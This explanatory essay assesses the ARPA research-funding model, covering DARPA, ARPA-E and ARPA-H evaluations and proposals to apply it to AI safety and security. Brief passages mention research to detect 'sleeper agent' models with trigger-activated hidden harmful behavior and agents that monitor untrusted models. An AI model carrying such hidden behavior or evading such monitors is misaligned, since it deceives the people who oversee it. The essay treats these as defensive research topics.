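# The ARPA model as a blueprint for government AI safety and security research

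## How the ARPA model works and why some want it for AI safety

The ARPA model is a way of funding research in which a flexible public agency hires technical experts as program managers for a few years and gives each of them broad control over a budget. Program managers decide which problem to attack, choose the universities and companies that will work on it, and change or stop the work as results come in. The name comes from the US Department of Defense's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, which helped create the internet and GPS. Several writers and policy groups want more public research to run this way, and some of them have proposed it for AI safety and AI security research. AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, while AI security research tries to protect those systems from attack and theft and to defend society against attacks that use AI.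 Whether governments should fund this work as DARPA funds defense technology depends on how well the model has worked elsewhere and how closely AI research resembles the fields in which agencies have tried it.

The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the Department of Defense founded ARPA the next year to spare the United States further technological surprises. The agency became DARPA in 1972, when "Defense" was added to its name. Decades after ARPA's founding, other parts of the US government copied it. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) lists agencies for homeland security (HSARPA, 2002), intelligence (IARPA, around 2006) and energy (ARPA-E, which Congress authorized in 2007 and first funded in 2009). ARPA-H, for health, followed in March 2022. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds work in many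 fields, formally opened in 2023. According to a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, DARPA had about $4 billion in 2023, ARPA-H $1.5 billion and ARPA-E $470 million.

### Four elements

The defense analyst Richard Van Atta has warned that anyone who gives a single answer to what DARPA is does not understand it. Azoulay and colleagues nonetheless identified four elements that DARPA and ARPA-E have in common. They drew largely on other scholars' interviews and oral histories, and on a National Academies review of ARPA-E in which all four researchers took part. DARPA has let almost no outside scholars into its archives. Their list therefore describes how the agencies work but does not establish whether these practices cause the agencies' successes.

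The agency itself has to be flexible. DARPA and ARPA-E sit outside the ordinary chain of command in their departments, and ARPA-E's director reports directly to the Secretary of Energy. Neither has its own laboratories, which helps keep the hierarchy short. DARPA has roughly 100 program managers in six offices, and ARPA-E has about 15, called program directors, who all report to one deputy director. Both agencies can hire outside civil service rules, and their managers usually stay three to five years. Both also have other transaction authority, which lets them sign research agreements outside the standard US rules for contracts and grants. Flexible contracts let a DARPA manager get millions of dollars to a researcher almost overnight.

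Program managers at an ARPA-style agency develop programs from the bottom up. They look for technical needs that nobody is meeting and that well-targeted funding might help meet. At DARPA, managers ask military liaisons what they need and ask scientists what might meet those needs, sometimes by flying a group of scientists in to brainstorm.

The manager also chooses the universities, companies or laboratories that will do the research, known as performers. Most public funders leave this choice to peer review, in which outside experts score each proposal and those with the highest average scores get funded. Azoulay and colleagues object that averaging favors proposals that nobody strongly dislikes, and they cite evidence that reviewers mark down novel ideas. A DARPA manager doesn't need outside reviews. ARPA-E, which has less political protection, collects reviews but treats them as advice,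 and its program directors often fund proposals that would have been rejected on score alone.

Active management, the fourth element, is where the ARPA model differs most from ordinary grants. A university scientist with a grant normally runs the project alone until the money ends. ARPA performers report every quarter against milestones, which are technical targets with dates, and the manager can change the tasks, the budget or the targets, or cancel the project. A reasonable objection is that researchers do better work when they have more freedom. In 2011 Azoulay and two coauthors found that scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who may change direction as they like, publish more high-impact papers than similar scientists whom the National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund for predefined aims. This suggests that taking freedom away from researchers does some harm. The 2018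 paper argues that under the ARPA model the manager has that freedom instead, and explores by designing the program and picking the teams. This works only if the manager is good at those tasks.

DARPA has managed its projects more tightly in some periods than in others. In the 1960s and again in the 1990s, it tended to announce broad research areas and fund people it believed in. The directors George Heilmeier (1975–1977) and Tony Tether (2001–2008) instead required projects to pass reviews or end. DARPA's most famous success, the network that grew into the internet, dates from the 1960s, so it is weak evidence for strict milestones.

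### One program from pitch to close

Suppose ARPA-E hires a program director on a three-year contract. The director first looks for a challenge worth a program by talking to researchers and companies and holding workshops, then pitches the idea to the agency's leaders, who accept it or ask for more exploration. This can take up to 18 of the 36 months, and each director typically creates just one program. In Azoulay and colleagues' example, the program has $30 million, enough for ten teams at $3 million each.

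The program needs a target specific enough to tell whether a team has met it. For example, GRIDS, ARPA-E's 2010 program on storing electricity for the grid, was open only to technologies with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, which the industry has since adopted as a benchmark. After receiving proposals and reviewers' comments, the director picks a set of projects that complement or compete with one another and justifies the choice to the agency's leaders. Some teams may exist only because the director introduced an academic to a commercial partner.

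The projects usually run for about three years. Each quarter the director reads the teams' reports and responds. A team doing well may get more money, and another may get a revised timetable. Teams that miss major milestones are far more likely than the rest to lose their funding, but ARPA-E has increased projects' budgets and lengths more often than it has cut them. The last step is transition, in which a result passes to someone who will develop, buy or use it. ARPA-E has a "tech-to-market" team for this, and in 2017 a National Academies committee told the agency to rethink it.

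Eighteen months of design and three years of research take four and a half years, so a director who serves a single three-year term leaves before the results are in. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that a program's failure therefore need not affect its director's next job. The limited discipline on directors comes largely from reputation, since those who impress their field go on to senior posts in it.

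### Why the elements may work only together

Azoulay and colleagues expect these practices to work better together than if a government adopts only one or two. They draw on the economics of the firm, in which practices are complementary when adopting one raises the return on another. For example, a manager who is free to back controversial proposals takes on more risk, and the power to end bad projects early limits that risk. Without that power, freedom in selection may do harm. Hiring experts for their independent judgment also complements giving them discretion, because they will expect to use that judgment at every stage and will be better prepared to do so.

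The paper presents this as a hypothesis, because nobody had tested how the practices interact in public research programs. If the hypothesis is right, DARPA's record is poor evidence that copying only its contracts or only its short terms of office would work.

Even the full bundle suits only some research. Azoulay and colleagues propose three tests for whether a problem is "ARPA-able". One is that it must have a clear mission, with measurable goals and sub-goals. High-energy physics fails this test because it has no practical goal. The NIH's BRAIN Initiative probably fails too, because scientists have no practical way to measure how well they understand the brain. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it behaves as it does, may fail for the same reason.

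The technology must also be young. Performance tends to follow an S-shaped curve as research effort accumulates, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as the technology nears its limits. An ARPA agency should work on technologies near the bottom of the curve, which already exist but which few people have explored and which have much room to improve.

The last test is whether something in the market keeps private firms from doing the work or bringing it into use. For example, a new energy technology needs a lot of capital and must compete with established suppliers as soon as it goes on sale. Secrecy rules may stop a defense firm from selling its product elsewhere. Drug development fails this test, because start-ups routinely take a compound through early trials and then sell to a larger company that completes development.

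### The case from progress studies

Progress studies is a loose movement of writers and researchers who ask why science and technology advance faster in some times and places than in others, and how better institutions might speed them up. They often cite DARPA as an example. Benjamin Reinhardt offered an explanation for the agency's success in a 2020 essay, which the economist Tyler Cowen excerpted in *Why and how does DARPA work?* (2020) on the blog Marginal Revolution.

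In Reinhardt's account, program managers take on control and risk that would otherwise fall to the agency's leaders and to performers, the teams that do the research. The leaders have only one official checkpoint before a program starts, and performers have less control than grant holders because the manager can move money quickly. The manager builds a high-risk program out of lower-risk projects. Each team has a task it can probably complete, and the main risk is that the results won't combine into a new technology. Reinhardt estimates that they do in only 5 to 10 programs out of 100. Because the manager takes on that risk, DARPA can work on problems that span many teams, none of which could sensibly make its own work depend on the whole program succeeding.

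Reinhardt cautioned that so much depends on the talent of individual managers that "the ARPA model" may have less structure than the term suggests. In a follow-up essay, *How can we enable more science fiction to become reality?*, Reinhardt proposed building a private version, part nonprofit and part business, for technology too close to research for a start-up and too heavy on engineering for a university.

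Janika Schmitt, Jassi Pannu and Jacob Swett made a related case for health in *How ARPA-H's Use-Inspired Research Can Accelerate Progress in Health* (Institute for Progress, 2023), for which they interviewed more than twenty experts. They observed that committees of scientists award NIH grants, whereas at ARPA-H a single manager who knows the subject makes the risky decisions. They also observed that performance reviews and a short term in the job create urgency for that manager. Azoulay and colleagues saw the short term as a weakness because it loosens accountability. Both may be right, since a manager with a deadline may hurry but not have to answer for what happens afterwards.

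The ARPA-H essay notes that HSARPA has struggled to turn prototypes into widely used technology, and that ARPA-H has no obvious customer of the kind DARPA has in the Pentagon. It suggests prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone succeeds in making it. It also recommends that ARPA-H weigh the danger of misuse when deciding which technologies to develop first, an idea that reappears in IFP's work on AI.

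These essays grew out of complaints that ordinary grantmaking is slow and too cautious. In *Preparing for Launch* (August 2025), the Institute for Progress wrote that American researchers wait up to 20 months for grant money and that lead scientists spend almost half their time on the paperwork. Reinhardt (2022), in *Fund Organizations, Not Projects*, cited studies in which federal funders chose safe work even when they had a mandate to be bold.

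People close to IFP have also proposed remedies other than an ARPA. In a 2022 paper for a joint program of IFP and the Federation of American Scientists, Reinhardt proposed that the National Science Foundation (NSF) spend $100 million a year for ten years on 5 to 15 independent research organizations, with philanthropic donors also contributing. Another $100 million a year would support up to two outstanding ones indefinitely. The reasoning resembles the argument for program managers, that whoever designs the research should control the money. But under this proposal the outside organizations would have that control, and the government would only set broad aims and judge the results afterwards.

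Caleb Watney, a co-founder of IFP, made a similar case in August 2025. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), he proposed 25 "X-Labs", independent research organizations that would each receive $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. In May 2026 NSF announced its own X-Labs initiative, worth $1.5 billion over a decade. That averages $150 million a year, while Watney's 25 labs would have needed $250 million to $1.25 billion a year. The NSF initiative also uses some ARPA practices. R&D World reported that its awards depend on milestones and use other transaction agreements. Its head, Adam Russell, previously worked at IARPA, DARPA and ARPA-H, according to *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026). The initiative's early focus includes quantum systems and scientific instruments.

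Two former DARPA program managers, John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt, doubt that the United States needs more agencies like it. In an essay summarized in the Good Science Project's *It's a DARPA-filled Week*, they argue that the country's real advantage was its ability to adopt and spread inventions, and that it has lost sight of this, a problem new ARPAs would do little to fix.

### From science funding to AI safety and security

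*Preparing for Launch* also presents IFP's argument on AI. IFP holds that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as which ones arrive. An AI system that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them or defenders fix them, and much depends on who has it first. AI companies have some reason to prevent misuse of their own models, but IFP fears that in the worst case their incentives will be small compared with the risk to the public, and nothing guarantees that defenses will improve as fast as means of attack.

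IFP estimated that technical research on misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that people did not intend) made up around 2% of published AI papers and received roughly $100 million a year. The funding figure is probably out of date. In a later call for proposals, IFP cited a $25 billion commitment from the OpenAI Foundation, though that sum covers curing diseases as well as resilience to AI.

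Neglect by industry is a reason for someone else to pay, and it meets the third ARPA-able test, but it does not show that program managers would spend the money better than peer reviewers, prize committees or independent laboratories. IFP's essay recommends more flexible funding, with NIH and NSF making more use of other transaction authority to give block grants to whole institutions and to award small grants quickly. This is well short of recommending an "ARPA for AI safety".

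The essay introduces the Institute for Progress' *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection of 16 proposals, nine on science and seven on security. The security proposals include a sprint to protect American AI from theft or attack by hostile states, an effort led by the Defense Department to find "sleeper agents" (models with hidden harmful behavior that a trigger can set off), and the Great Refactor, which would use AI to rewrite vulnerable open-source code. Kathleen Fisher, then head of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said in a contributed statement that research on guardrails for advanced models must go much faster.

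The original proposals were aimed mainly at the US government. In its 2026 call for a second round, the Institute for Progress (IFP) also invited projects that philanthropy alone could fund. Applicants send a pitch of 200 to 400 words, and IFP helps the best applicants write a full plan and find a funder. The ideas it wants include AI agents that investigate what goals another model has acquired in training, and agents that monitor an untrusted model while it works for signs that it has been compromised. The advisory panel includes Fisher, who now runs ARIA, and Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair.

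The first-round proposals have followed different routes. Herbie Bradley, who co-wrote the Great Refactor, won philanthropic grants to explore founding a nonprofit. Sella Nevo is pursuing the plan against hostile states at the research institute RAND. Patrick Shafto, who proposed using AI and mathematics to verify critical systems, is building mathematical tools at DARPA.

Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) calls for a more centralized alternative: a new public-private project that would compel the leading AI companies to cooperate on safety and would test the riskiest models in secure government data centers. Hammond suggested that the project might still distribute its research money through DARPA-style programs.

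The Federation of American Scientists has published a plan that works through existing agencies. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, expects companies to fix the failures that drive customers away. They have less reason to pay for basic research on why models behave as they do, for defenses against hostile states, or for preventing accidents among many interacting AI agents, where liability may be unclear. Much of the expertise is outside government laboratories, so the plan centers on a consortium of government, AI companies and universities, led jointly by DARPA and NSF. Companies would provide access to their models and computing credits, and would keep full commercial rights to the results. The plan would use other transaction authority to limit paperwork.

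Kraprayoon would match the type of funding to the state of the research. NSF would give small, fast grants for fundamental questions, and focused research organizations (temporary bodies that each pursue one goal) would take on problems with clear milestones. DARPA and IARPA would run the riskier programs with national security uses. ARPA-style funders have already started programs in the field, such as AI Forge and Safeguarded AI.

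The plan's most original part is a fellowship that would hire researchers for fixed terms to run NSF's fast grants, at around $40 million a year including the grants. Those who did well could become program managers at DARPA or program officers at NSF. Of the four elements, the fellowship has the short terms and possibly the discretion in selection, but little of the program design or active management, because the grants are small and go to separate projects. If Azoulay and colleagues are right that the elements work as a bundle, the fellowship should capture only part of the benefit. Kraprayoon notes that agencies could test this with a pilot, which would cost $5 million to $10 million and need no new law.

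## Case histories and audits of DARPA and ARPA-H

Most of what outsiders know about DARPA comes from histories, interviews with former managers, and government audits. These sources can show how a result came about, including who had the idea and who used the product. They provide much weaker evidence about whether the ARPA model caused the result, because writers tend to pick programs that succeeded and few scholars have seen the agency's internal records. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists explanations of DARPA's success, such as its independence, its sense of mission, and a portfolio big enough for many attempts, and calls them predictions.

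Three DARPA programs in computing come closest to AI safety and security research. One of them missed its main goal.

### Strategic Computing

Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent about $1 billion on top of its usual computing research trying to achieve machine intelligence. *Strategic Computing* (2002), by the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, is a history of the program. DARPA planned to advance chips, computer architecture and AI software together, so that progress in each would support the others. It would then demonstrate the technology in three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

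The program never achieved machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman credit it with significant advances in individual technologies, but found that a shared goal did not solve the problem of coordinating so many projects. Reinhardt assigns this risk to the program manager.

The verdict on Strategic Computing also depends on when it is made. In 1993, someone judging the program by its stated aim would have called it a failure. But it helped fund Carnegie Mellon University's early self-driving vehicles, and driverless cars reached the public decades later. Anyone judging the program today has to guess how much of the later progress would have happened without it.

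### HACMS

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) had the narrower aim of building vehicle software that attackers could not take over. It used formal methods, in which programmers write software along with a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. ARIA's Kathleen Fisher was its first program manager. DARPA started the work in 2012, and Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes demonstrations five years later. One HACMS project, shared by Boeing, Rockwell Collins and three research groups, had $18 million for four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*.

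DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) describes how a "red team" of hired hackers first took control of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, divided its software into sealed partitions, and later applied the same approach to the helicopter. The red team had six weeks to break into the improved helicopter and failed. DARPA next gave the hackers access to the partition that ran the camera, and they could not get out of it, even when they tried again with two test pilots in the air.

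The partitions depended on seL4, a small program at the core of the system that controls which parts may communicate. Researchers had proved that seL4 kept the partitions separate, but they had not proved all the other software on board correct. The tests therefore support the limited conclusion that a break-in elsewhere need not spread if the critical parts are verified and isolated.

DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving trucks. In December 2023 it chose HACMS as its most impactful program with ten years' hindsight, according to *SMACCM*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. Yet in 2025 DARPA was still urging the Pentagon to adopt formal methods quickly, while acknowledging that many developers lack the necessary expertise and that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones. HACMS reached its technical aim in about five years, but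 eight years after the demonstrations it had not changed how the Pentagon normally builds software.

A program like this suits the ARPA model because everyone can see whether the red team got in. Strategic Computing had no comparable test for machine intelligence, and much of alignment research also lacks one.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to August 2025, DARPA, with ARPA-H as a partner, ran a contest to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* puts the prize money at $30.5 million. The program manager, Andrew Carney, oversaw the contest, but the teams chose their own methods, so it is better evidence about choosing a good problem than about active management.

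Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal and seven reached the final. In the final, their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on real programs in which the organizers had planted 63 bugs. Together the teams found 54 of these (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% of the planted bugs and patched 25%. The contest doesn't account for all of that improvement, because commercial language models got better over the same year and the organizers dropped a rule that had stopped teams from submitting patches for bugs they hadn't found themselves.

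DARPA also advertised a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost per successful submission, which could be a proof that a bug exists, a patch, an assessment of a bug report, or a bundle of these. It is therefore not the cost of fixing a bug. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final and patched 43 planted bugs, which works out to roughly $8,300 per bug. This overstates what one system would cost, since the teams duplicated one another's work and did other tasks as well. Neither figure includes prizes or two years of development.

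Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested how difficult the planted bugs were. Their group includes contestants and people from a company that helped run the contest. Fuzzing, a standard technique that runs a program on many varied inputs to make it crash, could find 34 of the 63 bugs. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, could correctly patch 33 when the researchers gave it an input that triggered each bug. These conditions were easier than the contest's, and the teams' systems did find 22 planted bugs that fuzzing missed. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored almost 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running after close competitors' systems had stopped.

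Some patches looked right but were wrong. A patch can stop a crash without fixing the underlying error, or can change what the program does. Zhang and colleagues found that about 84% of the winner's patches and 79% of the runner-up's were accurate, compared with less than a third for two other finalists.

The systems also found bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA initially reported 18 such bugs and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which teams had patched 12. Woeste, whose organization coordinated the disclosures, counted 27 reproduced issues, but some of these were not security problems by the affected projects' own standards.

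All seven finalists agreed to release their code. More than six months later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) called the systems "largely unusable" outside the teams that built them. The code relied on cloud infrastructure that the organizers had shut down after the final, and the winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that system, built a framework that runs such tools locally. They moved the winning system to it and then found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

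The teams have continued to find bugs. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million to reward them for using their systems on important software, and by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reported. DARPA paid out $830,000 of that. Operators of critical infrastructure, whom the program was meant to help, have been slower to adopt the systems. Theori, the third-place team, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators did not understand how the systems would work for them, and others could not get permission.

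It is harder to say whether DARPA's contest was necessary. AI companies now sell models that find serious vulnerabilities, and they would probably have developed that ability without it. Members of the contest's teams told Cybersecurity Dive that their tools are much cheaper to run than those models and can check their own fixes. If so, the contest's main contribution may be tools that defenders with little money can afford, which is a better reason for public funding than the discovery that AI can find bugs.

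### How often programs succeed

HACMS and the AI Cyber Challenge are not a fair sample of DARPA's work. Reinhardt estimates that 5 to 10 of every 100 programs produce transformative research. This is best treated as an informed guess, because DARPA's records are too poor to support a complete count of outcomes and "transformative" has no agreed definition. In the passage that Marginal Revolution quoted, Reinhardt also estimated that DARPA ends only 10% of projects early. If both figures are about right, most programs that don't produce transformative research still run most of their projects to the end, and canceling weak projects can explain only part of the agency's success.

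The estimated success rate matters a great deal for a small portfolio. If each program has the same independent chance *p* of a transformative result, the chance that none of *n* programs produces one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For ten programs, this is about 60% (0.95^10) at a 5% success rate and about 35% (0.90^10) at a 10% rate.

A government that funded ten AI safety programs could therefore manage all of them well and still produce no transformative result. That outcome would also be weak evidence about the model, since it is only about 1.7 times as likely at the 5% rate as at the 10% rate. To have a 90% chance of at least one transformative result, the government would need 22 programs at the 10% rate or 45 at the 5% rate. At $30 million each, the size of the example program in the previous section, they would cost $660 million or $1.35 billion.

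The calculation generously assumes that programs succeed or fail independently. Many AI safety programs would depend on similar guesses about how AI will develop, so one wrong guess could cause several to fail, which makes a run with no successes more likely. The calculation also counts a program as a success only if it transforms a field, though a program can be worth its cost without doing so.

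DARPA does much better by a lower standard. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson 2001) followed all 18 programs identified as starting in fiscal year 1991, regardless of outcome. Twelve of them (67%) achieved transition, meaning that their products went into military systems in use or in major development. An industry study of new products suggested that 18% to 25% would be a normal rate.

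This study is some of the best evidence on DARPA because it includes the failures, but DARPA paid for it and 1991 may have been an unusual year. Nine of the 18 programs either were set up to insert technology into military systems or were consortia in which companies shared the costs. Seven of those nine achieved transition, compared with five of the other nine. The 1991 products also had less impact on average than DARPA's other products of the 1990s, which suggests that the 1991 programs took fewer risks.

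Richardson also suggested that the rate was high because the researchers had looked harder. Their earlier list of the decade's transitions had missed half of the 1991 successes. DARPA's part in a technology drops out of the record as program managers leave and companies develop the technology further. Turnover also makes transition harder, and the study recommended matching managers' terms to the expected length of their projects, which would keep them from leaving before their results are in.

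The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had the same problem with records when it tried to measure transition across 150 DARPA programs completed between 2010 and 2014. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) reports that GAO could not calculate a reliable rate because DARPA defined and assessed transition inconsistently.

A review of ten completed DARPA programs, chosen at random, found that the two most important factors in successful transition were demand from the military or industry and a link to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally visible when a program began. Once a program was underway, working closely with likely users and achieving clear technical goals also helped. Ten cases are too few to establish how much each factor matters, but the finding about demand is a reason for caution in AI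 safety, where it may be unclear at the outset who would adopt a result.

GAO concluded that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority, left it to program managers and gave them little training for it. It recommended that DARPA assess transition plans at its regular program reviews, train managers more and share more technical data. The Department of Defense replied that the reviews already covered transition and that tailored training better suited managers' short terms. GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented. The dispute is partly about DARPA's purpose, since judging every program by early adoption would leave less room for ideas that nobody wants yet.

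### How managers fail

In Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, Joshua Elliott, a DARPA program manager from 2017 to 2023, described what goes wrong inside programs. In one program, Elliott had spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on software that extracted causal relationships from text. The plan had been reasonable, but large language models then arrived, and Elliott replaced most of the software with a model that worked as well or better on the first attempt.

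This case supports active management, because Elliott could change course without waiting for a grant to end. It also shows a risk for AI safety programs, whose methods may become obsolete before the research is finished. A milestone set three years ahead could keep a team working on a problem that no longer matters.

Elliott also took on too many programs, to the point where a manager might be handling eight programs and fourteen separate transitions, and was slow to learn how much attention collaboration needs. DARPA's style of management is demanding. Elliott's programs held several working calls a week and a meeting of up to 200 people every six months. Yet the agency traditionally hired managers for ambition, energy and communication skills, with little regard for management experience. Many came from universities, where they had had little chance to gain it.

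Elliott also observed that starting an ambitious program takes different skills from getting its results adopted, which can mean "knocking on a thousand doors" in the Pentagon. This fits GAO's criticism and suggests that an agency must do more than hire brilliant researchers and leave them alone. A new AI safety agency would draw on a small pool of experts, and many of the best researchers in that pool would never have run anything like a DARPA program.

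One former manager's memories can't show how common these failures are. Elliott thought few programs fail completely, since even those that miss their goals often advance a field. That is compatible with Reinhardt's low estimate, because an advance can be useful without being transformative.

### HSARPA and ARPA-I

The homeland security agency HSARPA is usually cited as evidence that DARPA's success did not come mainly from its rules, since HSARPA had similar rules and struggled. People involved in it told Elliott that a large part of its trouble was the lack of a clear mission. DARPA has a mission, which helps its managers decide which risks are worth taking, and a well-funded customer in the same department. HSARPA's difficulties show that a DARPA-like name and design are not enough, but they do not show whether the mission or the customer mattered more.

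The problem for ARPA-I, the infrastructure agency, has instead been funding. Congress authorized it in the infrastructure law of November 2021 but provided only $3.2 million for 2023, which was enough to plan an agency but far too little to run research programs on DARPA's scale. Elliott has argued that new ARPAs are worth having partly because the name persuades Congress to pay for research it would not otherwise fund, but with ARPA-I, Congress approved the name without paying for the research.

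### ARPA-H

ARPA-H has been well funded, starting with $1 billion for its first year. Its first director, Renee Wegrzyn, was a former DARPA program manager, and its early programs follow the DARPA pattern of ambitious technical goals. NITRO, announced in 2023, aims to make damaged joints regrow bone and cartilage. A precision surgery program funds imaging tools to help surgeons remove entire tumors while sparing healthy tissue. UPGRADE is meant to develop ways to find and fix software flaws across a hospital's many devices.

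The Trump administration dismissed Wegrzyn in February 2025. Jason Roos was acting director by August, and Alicia Jackson, who had also worked at DARPA, later took over. DARPA's directors also change with administrations, so a new director need not damage the model. But when Wegrzyn was dismissed, ARPA-H was less than three years old, had no famous successes to protect it, and had most of its programs at an early stage. An AI safety agency would be in a similar position in its first years, and its work could be more politically contentious than joint repair.

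The clearest results so far connected to ARPA-H are in security. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* presents the AI Cyber Challenge as a way to protect hospitals and patients. Since the contest, the runner-up, Trail of Bits, has worked with the US health department, of which ARPA-H is part, to look for flaws in medical devices. Cybersecurity Dive called this work the biggest success so far in bringing the technology to critical infrastructure, and a Trail of Bits engineer said it had fixed many vulnerabilities. The work is useful, but DARPA led the contest, so the results are little evidence of whether ARPA-H can produce medical breakthroughs by itself.

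Defenders of ARPA-H reply that it is too soon to judge. A new treatment must go through laboratory work, clinical trials and regulatory approval, which together often take more than a decade, and in late 2026 NITRO was little more than three years old. The reply is fair when the measure is patients' health, and DARPA itself waited about ten years before honoring HACMS. But an agency built around milestones can already learn whether its management works by recording which teams met their targets, which projects its managers changed or stopped, and whether anyone has agreed to pay for the next stage.

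## Statistical studies of ARPA-E and DARPA awards

ARPA-E has opened its internal records to researchers far more than DARPA has. The records include reviewers' scores even where a program director overruled them, so researchers can compare the projects ARPA-E funded with an estimate of what ordinary peer review would have chosen from the same applications. No other ARPA agency allows that comparison, so most of the statistical evidence on the model comes from ARPA-E.

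Much of the evidence also comes from a few people. Anna Goldstein co-wrote four of the studies below, two of them with Michael Kearney, who works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

### Overruling the reviewers

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examined 1,216 full proposals submitted to ARPA-E's targeted programs between 2009 and 2015. On average, three experts reviewed each proposal and scored its likely impact, technical merit, team and management plan from 1 to 5. ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals.

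For each program, Goldstein and Kearney identified the proposals that would have won on scores alone. ARPA-E's 2010 program on electric car batteries, for example, chose nine of 74 proposals, so its cutoff was the ninth-highest average score. Any winner that scored below the cutoff owed its selection to the program director's judgment.

Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, which cost $393 million in total, 55% had scored too low to be funded if directors had strictly followed the reviewers' ranking. That share would have been about 69% if directors' choices had been unrelated to the scores, so directors came much closer to disregarding the scores than to following them. They still agreed with reviewers to some extent, since each extra point in a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under strict ranking.

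Directors favored proposals that at least one reviewer rated very highly, and a low score from another reviewer did little to discourage them. Azoulay and colleagues hoped directors would use their discretion this way. Directors also tended to fund proposals that reviewers had called "creative", but that result is less reliable because Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words and "creative" appeared in only 2% of reviews.

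Goldstein and Kearney then checked whether the projects from below the line did worse. They counted papers, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment or a new company. They compared projects within the same program and adjusted for the initial budget and the type of organization. They ran 15 comparisons, using three ways of drawing the line and five measures of output, and 13 showed no clear difference. In the other two, projects that would have missed the cut on their lowest score were 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any output.

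A finding of "no clear difference" does not rule out a fairly large one. Projects below the line were an estimated 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a paper, but the margin of error runs from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely.

The study also can't show what ARPA-E lost by passing over higher-scoring proposals. Each project funded from below the line took the place of one, and Goldstein and Kearney had no data on what the rejected teams went on to do. Even if the two groups of funded projects did perform equally well, that would be a reason to hire expert program managers only if directors saw strengths that reviewers missed. The scores may instead predict so little that a lottery among competent proposals would have done just as well.

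### Changing and stopping projects

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used ARPA-E's records to study active management. They found that staff often modified projects, especially their timelines, and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Among the 165 finished projects in the selection study, the average length grew from 2.2 years to 2.7 and the average budget from $2.1 million to $2.4 million.

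Projects that staff shortened or cut were less likely to produce papers, patents or commercial interest than other projects of the same final size. Goldstein and Kearney concluded that active management reduces risk across the portfolio. This is plausible, but the cuts may also have caused some of the shortfall. A team that loses the last year of a three-year plan may have nothing ready to publish, because it would have paced its work differently for a two-year project. To find out whether the cuts were wise, ARPA-E would have to let some struggling projects continue and see how they turned out.

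The main evidence for managing researchers less closely is still Azoulay's 2011 study, in which Howard Hughes Medical Institute scientists, who had more freedom, published more high-impact papers than NIH grant holders. However, the institute also differs from the NIH in selecting people rather than projects, and funders of its type often support researchers for longer.

The NIH is also a poor stand-in for an ARPA agency. Its grants commit scientists to aims they set in advance, whereas an ARPA-E director can change the aims during a project. The 2011 result is therefore stronger evidence against fixed plans than against active management. None of these studies compares scientists who can change course on their own with scientists who need a program director's agreement, which is the comparison that matters most here.

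### ARPA-E against other funding

Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2018) compared ARPA-E awards with similar awards from the rest of the Department of Energy, where each branch leans heavily toward either basic or applied research. According to Azoulay and colleagues, ARPA-E awards led to patents more often and to papers at least as often, and were more likely to produce both. This supports the claim that ARPA-E works between basic and applied research. It is weaker evidence that the agency's managers get more out of the same work, because a program meant to invent something should produce more patents than one meant to explain something, whoever runs it.

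Goldstein and three other researchers then followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010 and compared them with rejected applicants, start-ups in a related government program, and other clean technology start-ups. The ARPA-E companies patented more than each of the three groups. They filed for patents at roughly double the rate expected from their age, field and earlier record, according to Laboratory Equipment's *ARPA Funding Gives Green Tech an Innovation Advantage*.

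The ARPA-E start-ups' business results were less impressive. They did better than the rejected applicants, but the researchers found no statistically significant advantage over other clean technology start-ups in survival, venture capital, or the chance of being bought or listed on a stock market. After 2010, 52% of the ARPA-E start-ups raised venture capital, compared with 40% of the others, a difference of three companies in a group of 25.

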